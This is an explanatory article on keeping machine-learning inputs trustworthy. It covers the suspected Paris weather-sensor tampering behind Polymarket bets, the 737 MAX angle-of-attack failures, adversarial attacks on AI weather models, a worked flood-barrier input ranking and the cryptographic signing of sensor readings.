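# Input integrity for machine-learning systems: checking sensor data, testing it against physics and keeping tamper-evident records

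## What input integrity means and where it can be lost

Input integrity is the property that the data reaching a machine-learning model is authentic, unaltered, fresh, complete and physically credible. A machine-learning system derives a rule from past examples and applies it to new data such as temperatures, prices, camera images or flow rates. That data is its only source of information about the world, so anyone who can falsify it can steer the system's decisions without breaking into the system. Engineers protect inputs with cryptography, which can show where data came from and whether anyone changed it on the way, and with tests of whether the data makes physical sense. Neither method proves that a reading (one value from a sensor, with its time and source) is true.

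### The Charles de Gaulle readings

In April 2026, Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world events, settled its bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris using a single weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April, the temperature at that station jumped by about 4 and 5 °C, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). On 15 April it had peaked at 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and begun to fall, then rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in twelve minutes while the humidity fell sharply. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported that the analytics firm Bubblemaps found no other station in the area with the same spike. Bets on the two days totaled roughly $1.4 million.

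Members of Infoclimat, a French weather forum, noticed the first jump and took it for a sensor fault. Storms can also bring sudden changes at sundown. Only the repeat on 15 April persuaded them that something else was going on, the forum's head said in MyToken's *Prediction Markets' Manipulation Problem Deepens as France Probes Weather Rigging*. Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. It cited "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as the sensor data, in a statement to DL News for *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*. From 19 April Polymarket used the station at Le Bourget airport instead. It let the earlier payouts stand, as Mealha (2026) noted in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*

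The reports differ on the temperatures, winnings and dates. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) gives a peak of 22 °C on both days, while DL News describes a winning bet on 21 °C for 6 April. Two reports put the winnings for that day at about $14,000, but Mealha puts them at almost €30,000. Mealha also dates the second jump to 19 April, probably confusing it with the change of station. For 15 April, NPR traced a $119 stake that made $21,398, and DL News found a different account that turned $500 into more than $3,000. Several people won, which explains some of the variation in the payouts but not the disagreement over the temperature.

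The popular story that someone used a hairdryer began as speculation on forums, and nobody has confirmed it. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the odd data to Météo-France, told DL News only that a portable heat source near the sensor could produce such a rise. The latest official account, *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by the French gambling regulator ANJ, says that the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and entrusted it to the national police office for cybercrime. The regulator wrote in July that someone may have hacked the sensors, but named neither a method nor a suspect. Its order to block Polymarket's website, which Polymarket (2026) said it would challenge, is based on gambling law and does not establish what happened to the thermometer.

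Settling these bets required only a comparison of one number with the terms of a contract, but a learned model given the same number would have had the same problem. Pilots and air traffic controllers also use the station's data for take-offs, landings and the choice of runway, Hallali told Insurance Journal.

### Five properties, and truth

"Data integrity" has a narrow and a broad meaning, and people who buy or sell it do not always say which they mean. In the narrow sense, data has integrity when it is "unchanged from its source", as ATIS's telecommunications glossary entry *data integrity* puts it. *The Age of Integrity* (2025), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, adds a broader sense, in which data must be correct from collection through every later use. If someone did warm the Paris sensor, its readings could still meet the narrow definition. The broad definition is the right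 goal but is hard to test directly, so it helps to split it into properties that an engineer can check separately.

Authenticity means the data came from the source it names. A reading labelled "Charles de Gaulle" is not authentic if a laptop elsewhere produced it. Absence of alteration means nobody, and no fault, has changed the value since the source issued it. The two properties are separate but depend on each other. Proof that a message came from a given station is of little use if someone could have rewritten its contents afterwards. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) treats them as separate services, and the entry reprinted in Synac's *data integrity service* adds that authentication depends by definition on integrity.

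Freshness means that the data is current. Yesterday's reading, even if genuine and unaltered, is wrong when presented as today's, and this can happen without an attacker. In the 2003 blackout that hit 55 million people in the United States and Canada, a control-room process had failed to refresh properly, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*.

Completeness means that nothing relevant is missing. It is easy to overlook because the remaining items can all be good. For example, deleting the evening of 15 April from the Paris record lowers the day's maximum from 21.9 to 18.8 °C without changing any of the other readings.

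Plausibility, the last of the five, means that the value could occur according to physics and statistics, given the season, the previous readings and the stations nearby. A temperature of 21.9 °C is normal for Paris in April, but a rise of 5 °C in twelve minutes at only one station, after the afternoon peak, is very unusual. The forum members and Hallali noticed this rise.

Suppose the suspicion is right and someone heated the air around the sensor. The reading still came from the station it named, nobody changed it in transit, it was current, and no reading was missing. It may have been accurate about the air touching the probe, but it was wrong about the weather in Paris. Authenticity, absence of alteration, freshness and completeness all concern what happens to a reading once it exists, and the air was heated before the sensor took the reading.

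Plausibility caught the Paris readings, but it too can fail. Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, study landowners who earn money for carbon stored in their soil. Instruments estimate the carbon from the light that the soil reflects, and most of the estimation models they tested read higher on drier soil. An owner who dries the site before the measurement collects payment for carbon that is not there. Honest sensors then deliver what they call "a true reading of an engineered reality". They write the reading of sensor *i* as

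*Yᵢ = θ + αᵢs + noise*

where *θ* is the true carbon content, *s* is the amount of manipulation and *αᵢ* is how strongly that sensor responds to it. Take a true value of 20 and a manipulation of 1, and leave out the noise. If two sensors both respond with a factor of 2, both read 22, exactly as they would over honest soil with a carbon content of 22. No comparison between them can expose the fraud. If their factors are 1 and 3, they read 21 and 23, and only one pair of values fits both readings: *θ* = 20 and *s* = 1.

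So adding more sensors of the same kind would not have helped, because the sensors have to react differently from one another to the manipulation. When Song and colleagues applied a calibrated moisture shift to 37,280 real soil spectra, methods that ignored the possibility of manipulation led to overpayments of up to 57 per cent, while their own estimate stayed close to the true value. However, they had no measurements of the same soil both wet and dry, and their method covers only manipulations whose effect on each sensor someone has already measured.

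### From the air to the decision

Data passes through a series of stages between the air at the airport and a decision. Four kinds of cause can corrupt it at each stage: faults, which can happen without intent; outsiders, who have no authorised access to the system; insiders, who do; and dishonest sources, who control the thing being measured and gain from the result, like the landowner with the dry field.

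Integrity can first be lost in the physical quantity being measured, before any data exists. A fault at this stage is a local disturbance, such as hot exhaust drifting past a thermometer. An outsider can heat the air around the sensor, an insider can move the station to a warmer spot, and a dishonest source can prepare the site to skew the readings.

A transducer then turns the quantity into an electrical signal. Transducers drift with age and collect dirt or ice. An outsider who can reach one can cover or damage it, a technician can miscalibrate it, and a dishonest source can install one that reads high.

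Software in the device converts the signal into degrees and attaches a time. A wrong calibration constant or a slow clock corrupts every reading from then on. An outsider can also corrupt the readings by exploiting a security flaw to load different software, and an insider can use ordinary maintenance access to add two degrees. If the dishonest source owns the device, it has that access too.

Network faults can lose, duplicate or garble messages. An outsider on the route can change messages, hold them back, or record them and resend them later. A relay's operator can do the same from inside. A dishonest source that runs its own connection can fake an outage whenever the readings are unwelcome.

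The database is the insider's best opportunity, because anyone with permission to correct records can also falsify them. Outsiders can get the same power by stealing a password. A failed disk or a botched software update can do as much damage, and a dishonest source may submit false figures as corrections. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from America's NSA and its domestic and foreign partners, tells organisations to guard data against both insiders and malicious network activity from the moment they take it in.

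Most systems compute features from raw readings, which are numbers such as an average or a maximum that the model takes as input. A programming error can corrupt this step, or an insider can change the formula. Even without an error or a dishonest insider, the choice of formula determines how much false data an attacker needs. The Paris contracts used the daily maximum, so a few minutes of readings decided the result. Had they used the daily mean, an excess of 5 °C lasting twelve minutes would have moved the result by about 0.04 °C. Polymarket's short-term bets on cryptocurrency prices had a similar weakness. Until 6 August 2026, each took its opening and closing values from single snapshots of a price feed, according to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), so a price had to be wrong only at one instant.

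Integrity can next be lost in the model. An insider can swap the model file, and outsiders or dishonest sources who contribute training data can corrupt what the model learns, which is known as poisoning. Even without an attack, a model may respond badly to genuine data unlike anything in its training. *The Age of Integrity* counts manipulation of the training data, model, input, output or feedback as an integrity violation.

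A decision can be compromised even when the data and the model are sound. In March 2025, a Polymarket contract with about $7 million in trading volume asked whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Public evidence showed that no qualifying agreement existed yet, but the contract paid out as "Yes". In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the case to argue that correct evidence offers no protection if the last step is insecure. In that system, holders of a digital token settle disputed outcomes by a final vote, so anyone who controls the vote can decide who gets paid. However, more than half of the disputes in their data arose simply because someone had proposed an outcome too early.

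### Hash, signature, residual and tolerance

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. A toy version adds the digits of a reading and keeps the last digit of the sum. The digits of 16.9 add up to 16, so its hash is 6. If someone changes the reading to 21.9, the hash becomes 2, which reveals the change. But 19.6 also gives 6, so an attacker would pick that value instead. Real hash functions produce fingerprints so long and irregular that nobody can feasibly find a second input with the same one. Even then, a hash helps only if the attacker can't replace the original fingerprint, because anyone who can replace both the reading and its hash leaves no mismatch.

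A digital signature closes that gap with a pair of keys. The weather station keeps a secret key and uses it to compute a signature over "Charles de Gaulle, 15 April, 16.9 °C". Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the secret key can make a valid signature for a reading of 21.9 °C instead. A signature shows that the holder of the key issued exactly this data. If the station had signed its readings, warming its thermometer would still have produced a false reading with a valid signature.

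The residual is the difference between a reading and the value predicted for it. The simplest prediction for a temperature is that it will not change. On 15 April that rule would have predicted 16.9 °C, but the station reported 21.9 °C twelve minutes later, so the residual was 5.0 °C. The tolerance is the largest residual that the operator accepts without an alarm. The Paris jump raises an alarm if the tolerance is 2 °C but not if it is 6 °C. If the tolerance is very low, every thunderstorm at sundown sets off an alarm, and the staff soon stop looking. But any tolerance above zero lets an attacker add a small error without raising an alarm. An error of 1.5 °C passes a 2 °C check and is enough to trigger a payout that begins one degree above the true value.

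The table sets these tools, and a few simpler ones, against the losses they answer.

| What goes wrong | Defence that answers it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sends data in the station's name | Digital signature made in the device | Data from anyone who obtains the secret key |
| Someone, or a fault, changes data on the network or in the database | Signature, or a hash stored out of reach | Changes that happen before the signing or hashing |
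| An old reading arrives as new | A time or running number under the signature | Readings from a device with a wrong clock |
| Readings go missing | Running numbers; a hash chain, in which each record's hash also covers the one before | Loss of the newest records, unless someone outside knows how many there should be |
| A sensor fails, or someone disturbs it crudely | Residual and tolerance | Errors smaller than the tolerance |
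| Someone changes the physical quantity itself | Sensors that respond differently to the change; stations beyond that person's reach | A change that moves every sensor equally |
| One false moment decides the computed feature | An average over a longer period | A falsification that lasts as long as the period |
| False examples enter the training data | Checks on origin and content before training | False examples that look ordinary |
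| The decision ignores sound data | Independent review, with penalties larger than the gain from cheating | Errors that nobody contests |

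## Finding the inputs that can cause a wrong decision

Few operators can apply all of these defences to every input, so the first step is to find the inputs that can cause a wrong decision. An engineer lists everything the system reads, traces each item to the decisions it affects, and ranks the items by how far a false value could move the outcome and how many sources someone would have to falsify to move it that far. An input that can reverse a decision on its own, and that a single person can falsify, goes at the top of the list.

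### From a list to a ranking

The list of inputs has to cover more than sensors. A self-driving car depends on its cameras and laser scanners, but also on a map, a clock, calibration constants and software updates, and a false value in any of them can change where it drives. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and vehicles controlled by AI, divides such machines into four layers: sensors and motors, the software that carries messages, the algorithms that perceive and decide, and the cloud services that supply maps and updates. Errors seldom stay in the layer where they start. A false signal to a laser scanner can hide an obstacle, and the planner may then steer into it. A safety filter that checks only the wording of instructions would not detect this, because the wording is harmless.

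Tracing works best backwards, from the decision to the features it uses and then to the devices, companies and network connections behind each feature. Two features that look separate in a diagram of the model may share a sensor or a supplier.

In a simple model, the output changes by a fixed amount *w* for each unit of an input. If the checks accept an error of up to *e* in that input, a false value can move the output by up to *w* × *e*. For example, if *w* is 0.5 per °C and *e* is 2 °C, the output can move by 1. Several things can make the effect of an error much larger than this.

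One is a threshold, where a small shift reverses the decision if the true value is close to the threshold but changes nothing if it is far away. An average over many ordinary days therefore hides the danger. In the Paris bets, a difference of one degree determined whether a bet paid out.

Small changes to many inputs can also add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model adds up 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01, and every input is off by 0.01. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel and the output moves by about 0.01. If someone chooses the signs of the errors so that they all push the output the same way, it moves by 1, a hundred times as far. Testing a model with random noise is therefore a poor way to estimate what deliberate falsification could do.

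Shared sources are harder to spot. If a model uses the average, maximum and rate of change of one temperature sensor's readings, a fault in that sensor can make all three features wrong at once.

Finally, the decision may change the next readings. A heating system normally corrects itself, because the room warms up, the thermometer shows it and the heater stops. If the thermometer always reads ten degrees too low, the heater keeps running in a room that is already hot.

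### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets an aircraft's wing. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The Boeing 737 MAX measures this angle with two vanes, one on each side of the aircraft. In manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, Boeing's MCAS software responded to a reading above a threshold by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS was a fixed rule, but it depended on its inputs just as a learned model does.

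The aircraft had two flight-control computers, each of which used the vane on its own side. Only one of them ran MCAS on any given flight, so MCAS did not use the other vane. After power-up, the left computer ran MCAS.

On 28 October 2018, technicians in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a replacement left vane to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The vane read about 21° too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it, and the installation test did not reveal the error, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT. On the next flight, MCAS activated 12 times before the crew cut the power to the stabilizer's motor. They landed safely and reported several faults, but did not mention cutting the power.

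The following morning another crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft, as flight 610. The flight recorder shows the vanes' readings 21° apart during the take-off run, at 23:20:16 UTC. As the nose wheel lifted, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall. At 23:21:12 the captain's altimeter showed 340 feet and the first officer's showed 570. At 23:22:48 the left vane read 18° and the right one −3°.

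MCAS could act only when the flaps were retracted. The crew had retracted them briefly once before, and when they did so again at 23:25:27, MCAS immediately pushed the nose down. The captain trimmed it back up, but MCAS pushed again thirteen seconds after the first push. This went on for minutes, until the captain handed the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. Near the end, a pull of 103 pounds on the column was not enough to stop the descent. All 189 people on board died.

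MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because the feedback had failed. When the vane works, lowering the nose reduces the measured angle, and MCAS then stops and returns the stabilizer to its earlier position. Here the reading stayed 21° too high however the aircraft moved. Each time the pilots used their trim switches, MCAS reset, waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again because the reading was still above the threshold.

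The harm the input could do had also grown during development. Boeing first limited each push to 0.6° of stabilizer movement, out of a physical maximum of 4.2°, and raised the limit to 2.5° after flight tests. This cut the number of uncorrected pushes needed to reach the maximum from seven to two. KNKT found that Boeing had not updated the stabilizer's safety assessment to reflect the change. A ranking of inputs goes out of date in the same way whenever someone gives a system more power to act on them.

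The false angle also reached the pilots by several routes. It set off the stall warning and distorted the airspeed and altitude readings on the captain's side, because the aircraft uses the angle to correct both. MCAS and the stall warning took their data from separate electrical outputs, but both outputs came from the same miscalibrated vane. The first officer tried to check the altitude by asking the air traffic controller, who answered 900 feet. But the controller's screen shows the altitude that the aircraft transmits, so the answer added no new information.

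An alert that the two vanes disagreed would have pointed to the cause. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to display this alert, but its supplier's software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. About 20 per cent of airlines had chosen that display, and Lion Air was not among them. KNKT concluded that the missing alert also made it harder for maintenance staff to find the faulty vane.

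Boeing accepted a single sensor because it had rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a class that allows one failure per 100,000 flight hours. KNKT argued that the proper rating was "hazardous", which allows at most one in ten million hours and usually requires two sensors. It estimated the vane's failure rate at one per million hours, but based this on a single failure in a young fleet. Boeing counted 25 false or genuine stall warnings around take-off on the 737 in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, or about one in ten million, and most of those came from faulty vanes. By that count the sensor was close to good enough even for the stricter class. Failure rates are useful for ranking accidental faults, but for deliberate falsification the relevant measure is how many vanes someone would have to tamper with, which for MCAS was one.

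The second accident was that of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. This time both vanes read normally during the take-off run, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019) by Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau. Shortly after take-off, the left reading rose to 35.7° and then to 74.5° within three quarters of a second, while the right one never exceeded 15.3°. At 05:40:00 UTC, after the flaps had begun to retract and the autopilot had disengaged, automatic trim lowered the nose for nine seconds. The pilots trimmed it up a little, but automatic trim lowered it again at 05:40:20.

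At 05:40:35 the pilots cut the power to the stabilizer, so the software's third command had no effect, but they could not move the stabilizer by hand. At 05:43:11 the recorder shows electric trim working again, and nine seconds later the software pushed the nose down one last time. All 157 people on board died. The NTSB, America's accident investigator, attributed the false reading to a vane that had broken off, most likely after hitting a bird, and complained that Ethiopia's final report left out the NTSB's evidence for this.

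A constant calibration error, present since the vane was fitted, and a sudden break in flight therefore had the same effect, and comparing the two vanes would have exposed both. The redesigned software compares them and does not activate MCAS if their readings differ by 5.5° or more. The gaps were 21° on the Lion Air flight and about 59° on the Ethiopian one. MCAS also now acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and never with more force than the pilots can overcome by pulling on the column. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, ordered the new software and a working disagreement alert for the whole fleet (*Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*).

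With two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but can't identify the faulty one, so it does nothing. That is acceptable for MCAS, because pilots can fly the aircraft without it, but a system that has to keep working needs a third source. Boeing is adding one to the 737 MAX, a "synthetic" angle of attack that software calculates from other measurements, as Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* describes. Under a Federal Register notice (2025), new MAX aircraft must have it one year after the regulator approves the largest version, the 737-10, and all others within three years. The system has passed its certification tests (Choi, *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload*, 2026), and the 737-10 made its last planned certification flight in July (Boeing, *737-10 completes final certification flight*, 2026). A calculated value is independent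 of the two sensors only to the extent that the measurements behind it are, so it needs to be traced like any other input.

### Small errors in a weather model

MCAS had one decisive input, but a weather model may also be easy to mislead, even though it has millions of inputs from so many sources that no single one seems to matter. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) tests this on GenCast, a Google model that learned to forecast from past weather. GenCast starts from the two most recent states of the global atmosphere, each a grid of values for variables such as temperature, wind and pressure. It predicts the next state, uses that to predict the one after, and repeats. In the tests, the grid had 65,160 points and more than five million values.

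No instrument measures such a grid directly. Weather services combine observations from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations with their previous short-range forecast, a process called data assimilation. A false observation can therefore affect the next forecast and, through it, later estimates of the atmosphere.

Imgrund and colleagues randomly picked 100 large towns and cities, and a date in 2022 for each. They then calculated which tiny changes to the grid would make GenCast predict extreme wind, heat or rain there two days later. "Extreme" meant a departure from the seasonal norm in roughly the top one per cent. On average, this took a noise level of about 0.08 per cent for wind and temperature, and less than 0.05 per cent for rain. At the highest level they allowed, 0.25 per cent, the forecast wind rose by 111 km/h, the temperature by 24.6 °C and the rainfall by 221 mm in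 twelve hours. Changes of this size could also hide real events. They erased the rain of Cyclone Amphan in 2020 from the forecast and moved the predicted path of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans.

In the paper's experiment, the attack could alter values across the whole grid, but the size of the changes was limited to a percentage of the normal "background error" (the gap between a short forecast and the state estimated once the observations are in). The attack therefore consisted of very small errors almost everywhere, all chosen to push in the same direction, as in the example of the 10,000 inputs. The paper's abstract describes the attack differently, as changing less than 0.1 per cent of the measurements, which sounds like one reading in a thousand.

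To see whether the attacks could be detected, the researchers used a statistical test for excess noise in the grid. They assumed that the defender knew the normal amount of noise exactly and that it never varied, which is better than any real weather service could manage. The test caught 3.07 per cent of the attacks on wind, 2.96 per cent of those on temperature and 0.20 per cent of those on rain. Against two older attack methods, which need larger changes, its detection rate was above 95 per cent in most cases.

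These are ideal conditions for that test, but the test measures only the total amount of noise. The attacker used the model to calculate the changes, so they also form a pattern, and a defender with the same model could look for that pattern. The 3 per cent figure does not show how well such a search would work.

Arif, Chen and colleagues reached a similar result with another learned model, FourCastNet, in *Forecasting Fails* (December 2025). They altered its starting data so that its forecast for the next day resembled the weather expected four days later. Changing only the temperature near the ground, one of 20 variables, was enough to shift the temperature forecast. When they confined the changes to part of South America, the forecast there changed but did not match their target, possibly because the model mixes information from neighbouring areas.

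They describe their changes as smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates. The temperature attack was 0.565 times the overall size of the noise, and the regional attack was 0.105 times. However, the noise covered all 20 variables and the attack only one. Per value changed, the temperature attack was 0.565 × √20, or about 2.5 times, as large as the noise. The same correction makes the regional attack about twice as large as the noise. The study shows that altering one variable can steer FourCastNet, but its evidence that nobody would notice is much weaker than that of Imgrund and colleagues.

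Because detection worked so poorly, Imgrund and colleagues advise delaying the large-scale use of AI weather models unless the models' data sources "can be fully trusted". How well the experiments support this advice depends on the assumptions behind them.

They assumed that the attacker had a complete copy of the model, which was realistic because the developers of most leading models had published them. An operator who keeps its model private makes the attack much harder, because the attacker would then have to learn by trial and error. With one trial per twelve-hour forecast, 1,000 trials would take about 500 days.

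Imgrund and colleagues also changed the finished grid, not the observations that go into it. They chose the limit of 0.25 per cent to represent less than the influence of one satellite among the hundred or so that feed the European forecasting centre. But that influence may not be enough to control a precise pattern across the globe, because the satellite's operator would have to find false observations that still produce the pattern after the weather service has blended them with everyone else's, a step called assimilation. The attacker would also have to predict the completed grid, because the calculation starts from it and it does not exist until the other sources have reported. And since each new forecast replaces the last, the attacker would have to keep up the deception until someone acts on it. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations, and point out that future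 models may take in raw observations directly, which would remove the obstacle of assimilation.

The advice to delay therefore goes further than the evidence. The experiments show that GenCast has little resistance to a false starting grid, but not that the owner of one satellite could falsify the grid in the way an attack requires. Neither study ran the same attack on a conventional forecast, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere from the same observations, so they don't show how much risk the learned models add. No service can fully trust a hundred satellites run by different countries, and if forecasting required that trust, conventional forecasting would have to stop too. Delay would also mean forgoing GenCast's predictions of extreme weather, which are better than those of the best conventional system.

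A better-supported precaution is to run a conventional forecast alongside the learned one and compare them every time. Comparing them only when the learned model predicts something extreme would miss an attack that hides a storm. Imgrund and colleagues object that a disagreement does not prove an attack, since the learned model is sometimes the first to be right. The comparison is still worth making, with a forecaster looking into each disagreement.

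### Five inputs to a flood barrier

An invented example shows how to combine the two numbers. A town's flood barrier closes automatically when the predicted peak of the river reaches 3.50 m. The prediction is

*P = L + 0.5U + 0.01R + 0.01F + 0.25S*

where *L* is the river level in the town in metres, *U* is the recent rise at a gauge upstream in metres, *R* is the rain of the past six hours in millimetres (the median of five rain gauges), *F* is the rain forecast for the next six hours in millimetres, and *S* is the wetness of the soil as seen by satellite, from 0 to 1.

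On that day *L* is 2.6, *U* is 0.8, *R* is 35, *F* is 25 and *S* is 0.8. The prediction is 2.60 + 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 3.80 m, so the barrier should close. False data must lower the prediction by more than 0.30 m to keep the barrier open. The existing checks accept a town level up to 0.80 m below the previous reading, and the other inputs cannot go below zero.

| Input | Largest reduction | False sources needed if each arrives separately | Rank | False sources needed if rain data shares one feed | Rank |
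|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town river level | 0.80 m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Upstream rise | 0.40 m | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Forecast rain | 0.25 m | 2, together with soil | 3 | 1, together with recent rain | 2= |
| Soil wetness | 0.20 m | 2, together with forecast | 4 | Not enough alone | 5 |
| Recent rain | 0.35 m | 3 of the 5 gauges | 5 | 1, together with forecast | 2= |

The ranking orders inputs by the number of false sources needed, fewest first, and breaks ties by the size of the reduction. If every input arrives separately, recent rain comes last. It can keep the barrier open by itself, but only if someone falsifies three rain gauges to shift the median far enough. Falsifying both the forecast and a soil reading has the same effect with two sources.

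Suppose tracing the connections shows that the rain gauges and the forecast both reach the barrier through one weather company's data feed. Whoever controls that feed can set both to zero and lower the prediction by 0.60 m. Recent rain therefore moves from fifth place to joint second, and having five gauges no longer protects against a false feed. Connecting the barrier directly to the existing gauges would help, whereas buying a sixth would not.

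The town gauge can also cause a wrong decision if it stands on the town's side of the barrier, because the level it measures may drop when the barrier closes. The prediction then falls, and the system may reopen the barrier during the flood even though nobody has falsified any data.

The order also depends on the day and on which mistake the town fears. If the true prediction is 3.55 m and the soil is just as wet, a false soil reading alone could keep the barrier open. The limit at zero doesn't protect against the opposite mistake, closing the barrier on a dry day and blocking the ships, because the false values are then too high. If no maximum is set, a false forecast of 200 mm adds 2 m to the prediction, while a false reading from the town gauge can add only 0.80 m before the gauge's check rejects it.

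## Proving which device sent a reading, and when

The town gauge, the first input in the flood barrier's ranking, sends its readings over a network the town does not control. The barrier's computer must therefore distinguish a reading the gauge has just sent from a forgery or a replay of an old reading. Cryptography can do this if the gauge and the computer agree on exactly what the gauge signs.

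### One signed reading, step by step

The gauge first turns its reading into bytes. It must use a canonical encoding, which means each reading can be written in only one way. If the gauge wrote its fields one after another as text, device 1 with message number 23 and device 12 with message number 3 would both start with "123". If the two devices shared a key, a signature made for one message could then fit the other. Text also allows the same level to be written as 2.6 or 2.60, which are different bytes, so a genuine signature fails if a program on the route reformats the number. Using whole numbers in fields of fixed length prevents both errors.

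| Field | Example | Bytes | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and quantity | Version 1, water level in mm | 2 | A signed temperature passes as a water level |
| Device number | 17 | 4 | The receiver does not know whose key to use |
| Counter | 48,213 | 6 | A repeated or missing reading goes unnoticed |
| Time | 3 November, 06:00:00 UTC | 8 | A reading that someone held back passes as current |
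| Value | 2,600 | 4 | There is no reading |

The gauge signs these 24 bytes with its secret key and adds the signature, which takes up another 64 bytes in common methods. The receiver then works through its checks in a fixed order:

1. Discard the message unless it is 88 bytes long and in a known format.
2. Look up the public key registered for device 17, and check that the key is still valid.
3. Verify the signature over the 24 bytes exactly as they arrived.
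4. Compare the counter with the last one accepted. An equal or lower number means a repeat, and a gap means that readings are missing.
5. Compare the time with the receiver's own clock, and reject the reading if they differ by more than, say, two minutes.
6. Store the new counter and pass the value on to the plausibility checks.

If the receiver stored the counter before verifying the signature, anyone could send it a forged message numbered 1,000,000. The receiver would reject the forgery, but it would then also reject every genuine reading until the gauge's counter reached that number. At one reading a minute, that would take almost two years. Both sides also have to keep their counters through a power cut, or the receiver may accept old readings again. An attacker could replay those readings to make a plant look normal when it is not.

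The counter does not reveal a delay. If someone holds back the 06:00 reading and everything after it, the 06:00 reading still has the next number in the sequence when it arrives at 08:00, and only its timestamp shows the delay. The timestamp depends on the gauge's clock, so someone who can set that clock a day ahead can collect readings today that will look current tomorrow.

If the link is two-way, the receiver can send the gauge a random number to sign together with the reading, instead of relying on the gauge's clock. Nobody could have made that signature before the number existed. For sensors that can't answer individual requests, *Toward Sensor Measurement Reliability in Blockchains* uses random values that the Ethereum blockchain, a public shared ledger, publishes every few seconds. The sensor signs the latest value along with its measurement and publishes both on the ledger, so the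 signing must have happened after the value was released and before the measurement was published. By the paper's estimate, this narrows the time of signing to a window of 72 to 180 seconds with 99.98 per cent probability, even if an attacker invests six billion dollars in influencing the random values.

Apple uses the same idea in Apple Reference Image, a camera mode for proving that a photograph is real, introduced with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. According to Apple (2026), the phone fetches a signed time token every 15 minutes on average and puts the latest one into the photograph as the lower bound on when it was taken. After the shot, the phone requests a second token as the upper bound. A phone that stays offline until the evening can still take a verifiable picture, but the window between the two bounds then stretches to several hours.

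### Shared keys, public keys and quantum computers

A small device can use a message authentication code instead of a signature. The gauge and the receiver share a secret key. The gauge computes a short code from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. A 16-byte code is enough, and even a very cheap processor can compute it quickly.

However, the receiver can also forge readings, because it has the same key. This hardly matters to a town that runs both the gauge and the barrier. But if the Paris weather station had shared a key with Polymarket, a bettor disputing a temperature could not have known which of them had produced it. Signatures avoid this problem because the receiver's key can check them but not create them.

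Shared keys are also harder to protect. If all gauges use the same key, a thief who extracts it from one gauge can imitate all the others. If each gauge has its own key, the server must store a copy of every key, which makes it a target for theft. A server that checks signatures needs only public keys, although it still has to stop anyone from replacing them.

Some sensors have processors too small for public-key signatures. *Securing Sensing in Supply Chains* (Pennekamp, Alder and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving such sensors shared keys that change after each shipment, or placing a more powerful trusted computer between the sensors and the database. I would be wary of shared keys here, because the company that hands them out is usually the shipper, which may want to hide a failed refrigerator.

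 Putting the stronger computer in between avoids that conflict only if the shipper cannot change its software.

A large enough quantum computer could calculate the secret key from the public key in the signature methods now in common use, whereas message authentication codes with long keys should remain safe. The NSA guidance recommends quantum-resistant signatures for training data. The case for them is weaker for live readings, because a signature forged years later can't change how a barrier responded at the time. It is stronger for a gauge that will stay in a riverbank for twenty years and can't accept a new signature method, and for records that may be needed as evidence decades from now.

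Quantum-resistant signatures are large. One made with ML-DSA, a standard that America's standards institute published in 2024, takes up at least 2,420 bytes. At one reading a minute, the gauge's signatures would grow from 92 kilobytes a day to 3.5 megabytes, and some low-power radio networks carry only a couple of hundred bytes per message. The gauge could instead attach a short code to each reading for immediate use and sign one hash covering each hour's readings, which would need 58 kilobytes a day for signatures. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) describes a different arrangement at Apple, in which the camera sensor makes a conventional signature and Apple's servers later add one that combines conventional and quantum-resistant methods.

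### Protecting the key and checking the software

Anyone who copies the gauge's secret key can sign as the gauge. Manufacturers can keep the key in a secure element, a small chip that makes signatures on request but never releases the key. A skilled attacker may still work out the key by measuring the chip's timing, power use or radio emissions. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026), a proposal for authenticating photographs, estimates that this takes physical access and equipment costing $10,000 to $100,000. It leaves defending against such attacks to the chip manufacturers and suggests requiring independent security certification. Giving each gauge its own key limits the damage, because the attacker has to repeat the work for every gauge.

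Some chips derive a key from tiny manufacturing differences, so they don't need to store one. Researchers at MIT are exploring how to use such differences to create shared keys in the factory, but one of them, Ruonan Han, told MIT News that the work was still "a preliminary trial".

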